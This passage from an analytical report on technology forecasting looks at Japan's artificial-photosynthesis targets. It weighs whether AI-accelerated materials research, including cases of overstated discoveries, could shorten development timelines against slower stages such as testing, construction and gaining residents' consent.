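Japan's environment ministry is more optimistic than the experts about artificial photosynthesis, partly because it uses a wider definition. Its goal of partial use by 2030 refers to electrolysis of carbon dioxide, which runs on electricity. For 2035, it aims to produce hydrogen from light-absorbing particles at 10% efficiency and from photoelectrochemical cells at 25%, compared with its estimates of about 1% and 10% today. The 25% target is higher than the 19.3% laboratory record, which was already close to the limit for the pair of semiconductors used. Meeting the target would therefore require a different pair, and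 the cells would also have to last much longer.

A related government project ends in 2028, after which the ministry will consider a local demonstration. Japan's Cabinet Office expects early use in the 2030s and says public acceptance, regulation and cost could be obstacles. If the demonstration goes badly or never starts, the 2035 date will look very doubtful.

### Could AI make the base rate too pessimistic?

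Nearly all the forecasting evidence in the earlier sections comes from a time when people did almost all research themselves. Mullins scored forecasts made between 1964 and 2000. Even the survey of 790 specialists closed in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. If AI greatly speeds up research, technologies could arrive well before the dates experts gave.

AI has already made computer searches for materials much faster. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list and found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful.

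Chemists later found that some reported discoveries were not new. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials. They attributed the error largely to the laboratory's software, which had mistaken known, disordered compounds for new, ordered ones. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers described a tantalum and chromium oxide designed by their system MatterGen. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later pointed out that researchers had reported the same compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

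The most widely quoted estimate of AI's effect on materials research was also unreliable. A 2024 paper by a doctoral student at MIT reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they used AI. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data and asked for it to be withdrawn.

In September 2025 a different MIT group published CRESt, a system that combines AI models with laboratory robots. Over three months, it explored more than 900 chemical mixtures, ran 3,500 tests and found an eight-element catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium in a fuel cell running on formate. This is much stronger evidence than a list of predicted crystals, because the robots made and tested the catalyst. But it was a catalyst for a fuel cell, and a solar-fuel device would need one that also lasts for years in sunlight.

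AI systems in late 2026 are much more capable than those behind most of these results, so the failures from 2023 to 2025 are weak evidence about what AI can do now. They are better evidence about where mistakes arise. In each of the crystal cases, the prediction took little time, and people found the problem only when they compared the prediction with real samples or old papers.

### What faster research can shorten

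AI can speed up the search for candidate materials, the design of equipment and the analysis of test results. How much this helps depends on how long the other stages take. In a hypothetical case, a solar-fuel device needs five years to find the right materials, ten to test them and run pilot plants, and ten to build factories. If AI made the search ten times faster, the total would fall from 25 years to 20.5.

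Testing is slow because developers have to find out how long a device lasts. The 100,000 hours that Atwater wants from a generator of liquid solar fuel is more than eleven years of continuous operation. Engineers can age a device faster with heat and bright light, and AI may get better at predicting which parts will fail. But before lenders finance a plant, they will want those predictions checked against devices that have spent years outdoors.

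For reactors, licensing is a smaller obstacle than construction. The Vogtle reactors took about four years to license and more than ten to build. To speed up licensing, a presidential order in May 2025 required the American regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and that July Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that uses AI to draft safety reports for licence applications.

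NISTEP's survey suggests that the steps that take a long time differ a good deal between the technologies. The table gives the expected time between technical success and use in Japan, and the share of experts who thought use would require work on regulation or on ethical, legal and social issues.

| Technology | Gap | Regulation | Ethical, legal and social issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse osmosis with half the pumping energy | 2 years | 15% | 2% |
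| Fuels from captured carbon dioxide | 4 years | 29% | 4% |
| Accelerators to transmute waste | 3 years | 42% | 29% |
| Fast breeders with a fuel cycle | 9 years | 45% | 39% |

The three-year gap for accelerators looks far too short for such large machines. The other figures are plausible, and they suggest that faster research would help fast breeders least.

Some people expect AI to change this, arguing that it will soon do more than research. It could plan construction, run factories and direct robots, and simulations could replace many of the physical tests. Past forecasts would then be a poor guide to any step. Trancik and colleagues mention a related possibility, that experts focus too much on obstacles and underestimate the combined effect of many small improvements.

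The opposing view is that AI shortens the search for ideas, but the delay then shifts to proving and building them. Desalination supports this view, because more permeable membranes save so little energy that even if AI designed one tomorrow, the price of water would hardly change.

AI would also improve competing technologies. In the middle estimate for artificial photosynthesis, suppose AI raises the chance of a working device from 30% to 50%, but better electrolysers lower the device's chance of winning on cost from 25% to 20%. The chance that every step succeeds then rises only from 3% to 4%, and the expected saving from $450 million to $600 million a year. If AI also speeds up building, so that the chance of mass production in time rises from 40% to 60% and output doubles to 40 million tonnes, the expected saving reaches $1.8 billion a year. On these figures, most of the benefit depends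 on whether AI can make factories and power plants quicker to build.

Getting residents' consent is probably the step AI can shorten least. Faster engineering won't win over residents who don't trust the operator of a nuclear waste site. Japan has known for decades how to seal high-level waste in glass but still has no site to bury it in.
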